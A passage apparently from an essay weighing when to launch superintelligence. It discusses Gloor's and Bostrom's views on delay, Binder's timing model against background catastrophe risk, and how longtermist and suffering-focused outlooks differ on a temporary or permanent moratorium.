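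On this view, delay itself does very little harm. Gloor notes that delaying space colonization hardly changes how many minds can eventually exist, unless the delay lasts millions of years or more. The quality of the future that follows is what matters. Bostrom similarly says that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they reduce existential risk.

The main drawback of waiting is the risk that some other disaster, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilization first. Bostrom describes a model by Binder (2021) in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of this background risk. For example, if other disasters had a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year of it raised the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1% of its current value.

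People with this outlook and people with suffering-focused views should therefore agree about slowing down any project that is past the peak. They may disagree about a project before the peak, and they will probably disagree about a pause that never ends. Bostrom fears that a temporary moratorium could become permanent, which would be a catastrophe for anyone who hopes for a vast and happy civilization. Someone whose main concern is suffering might regret it much less, since a civilization that never built superintelligence would probably be much less able to spread suffering beyond Earth.
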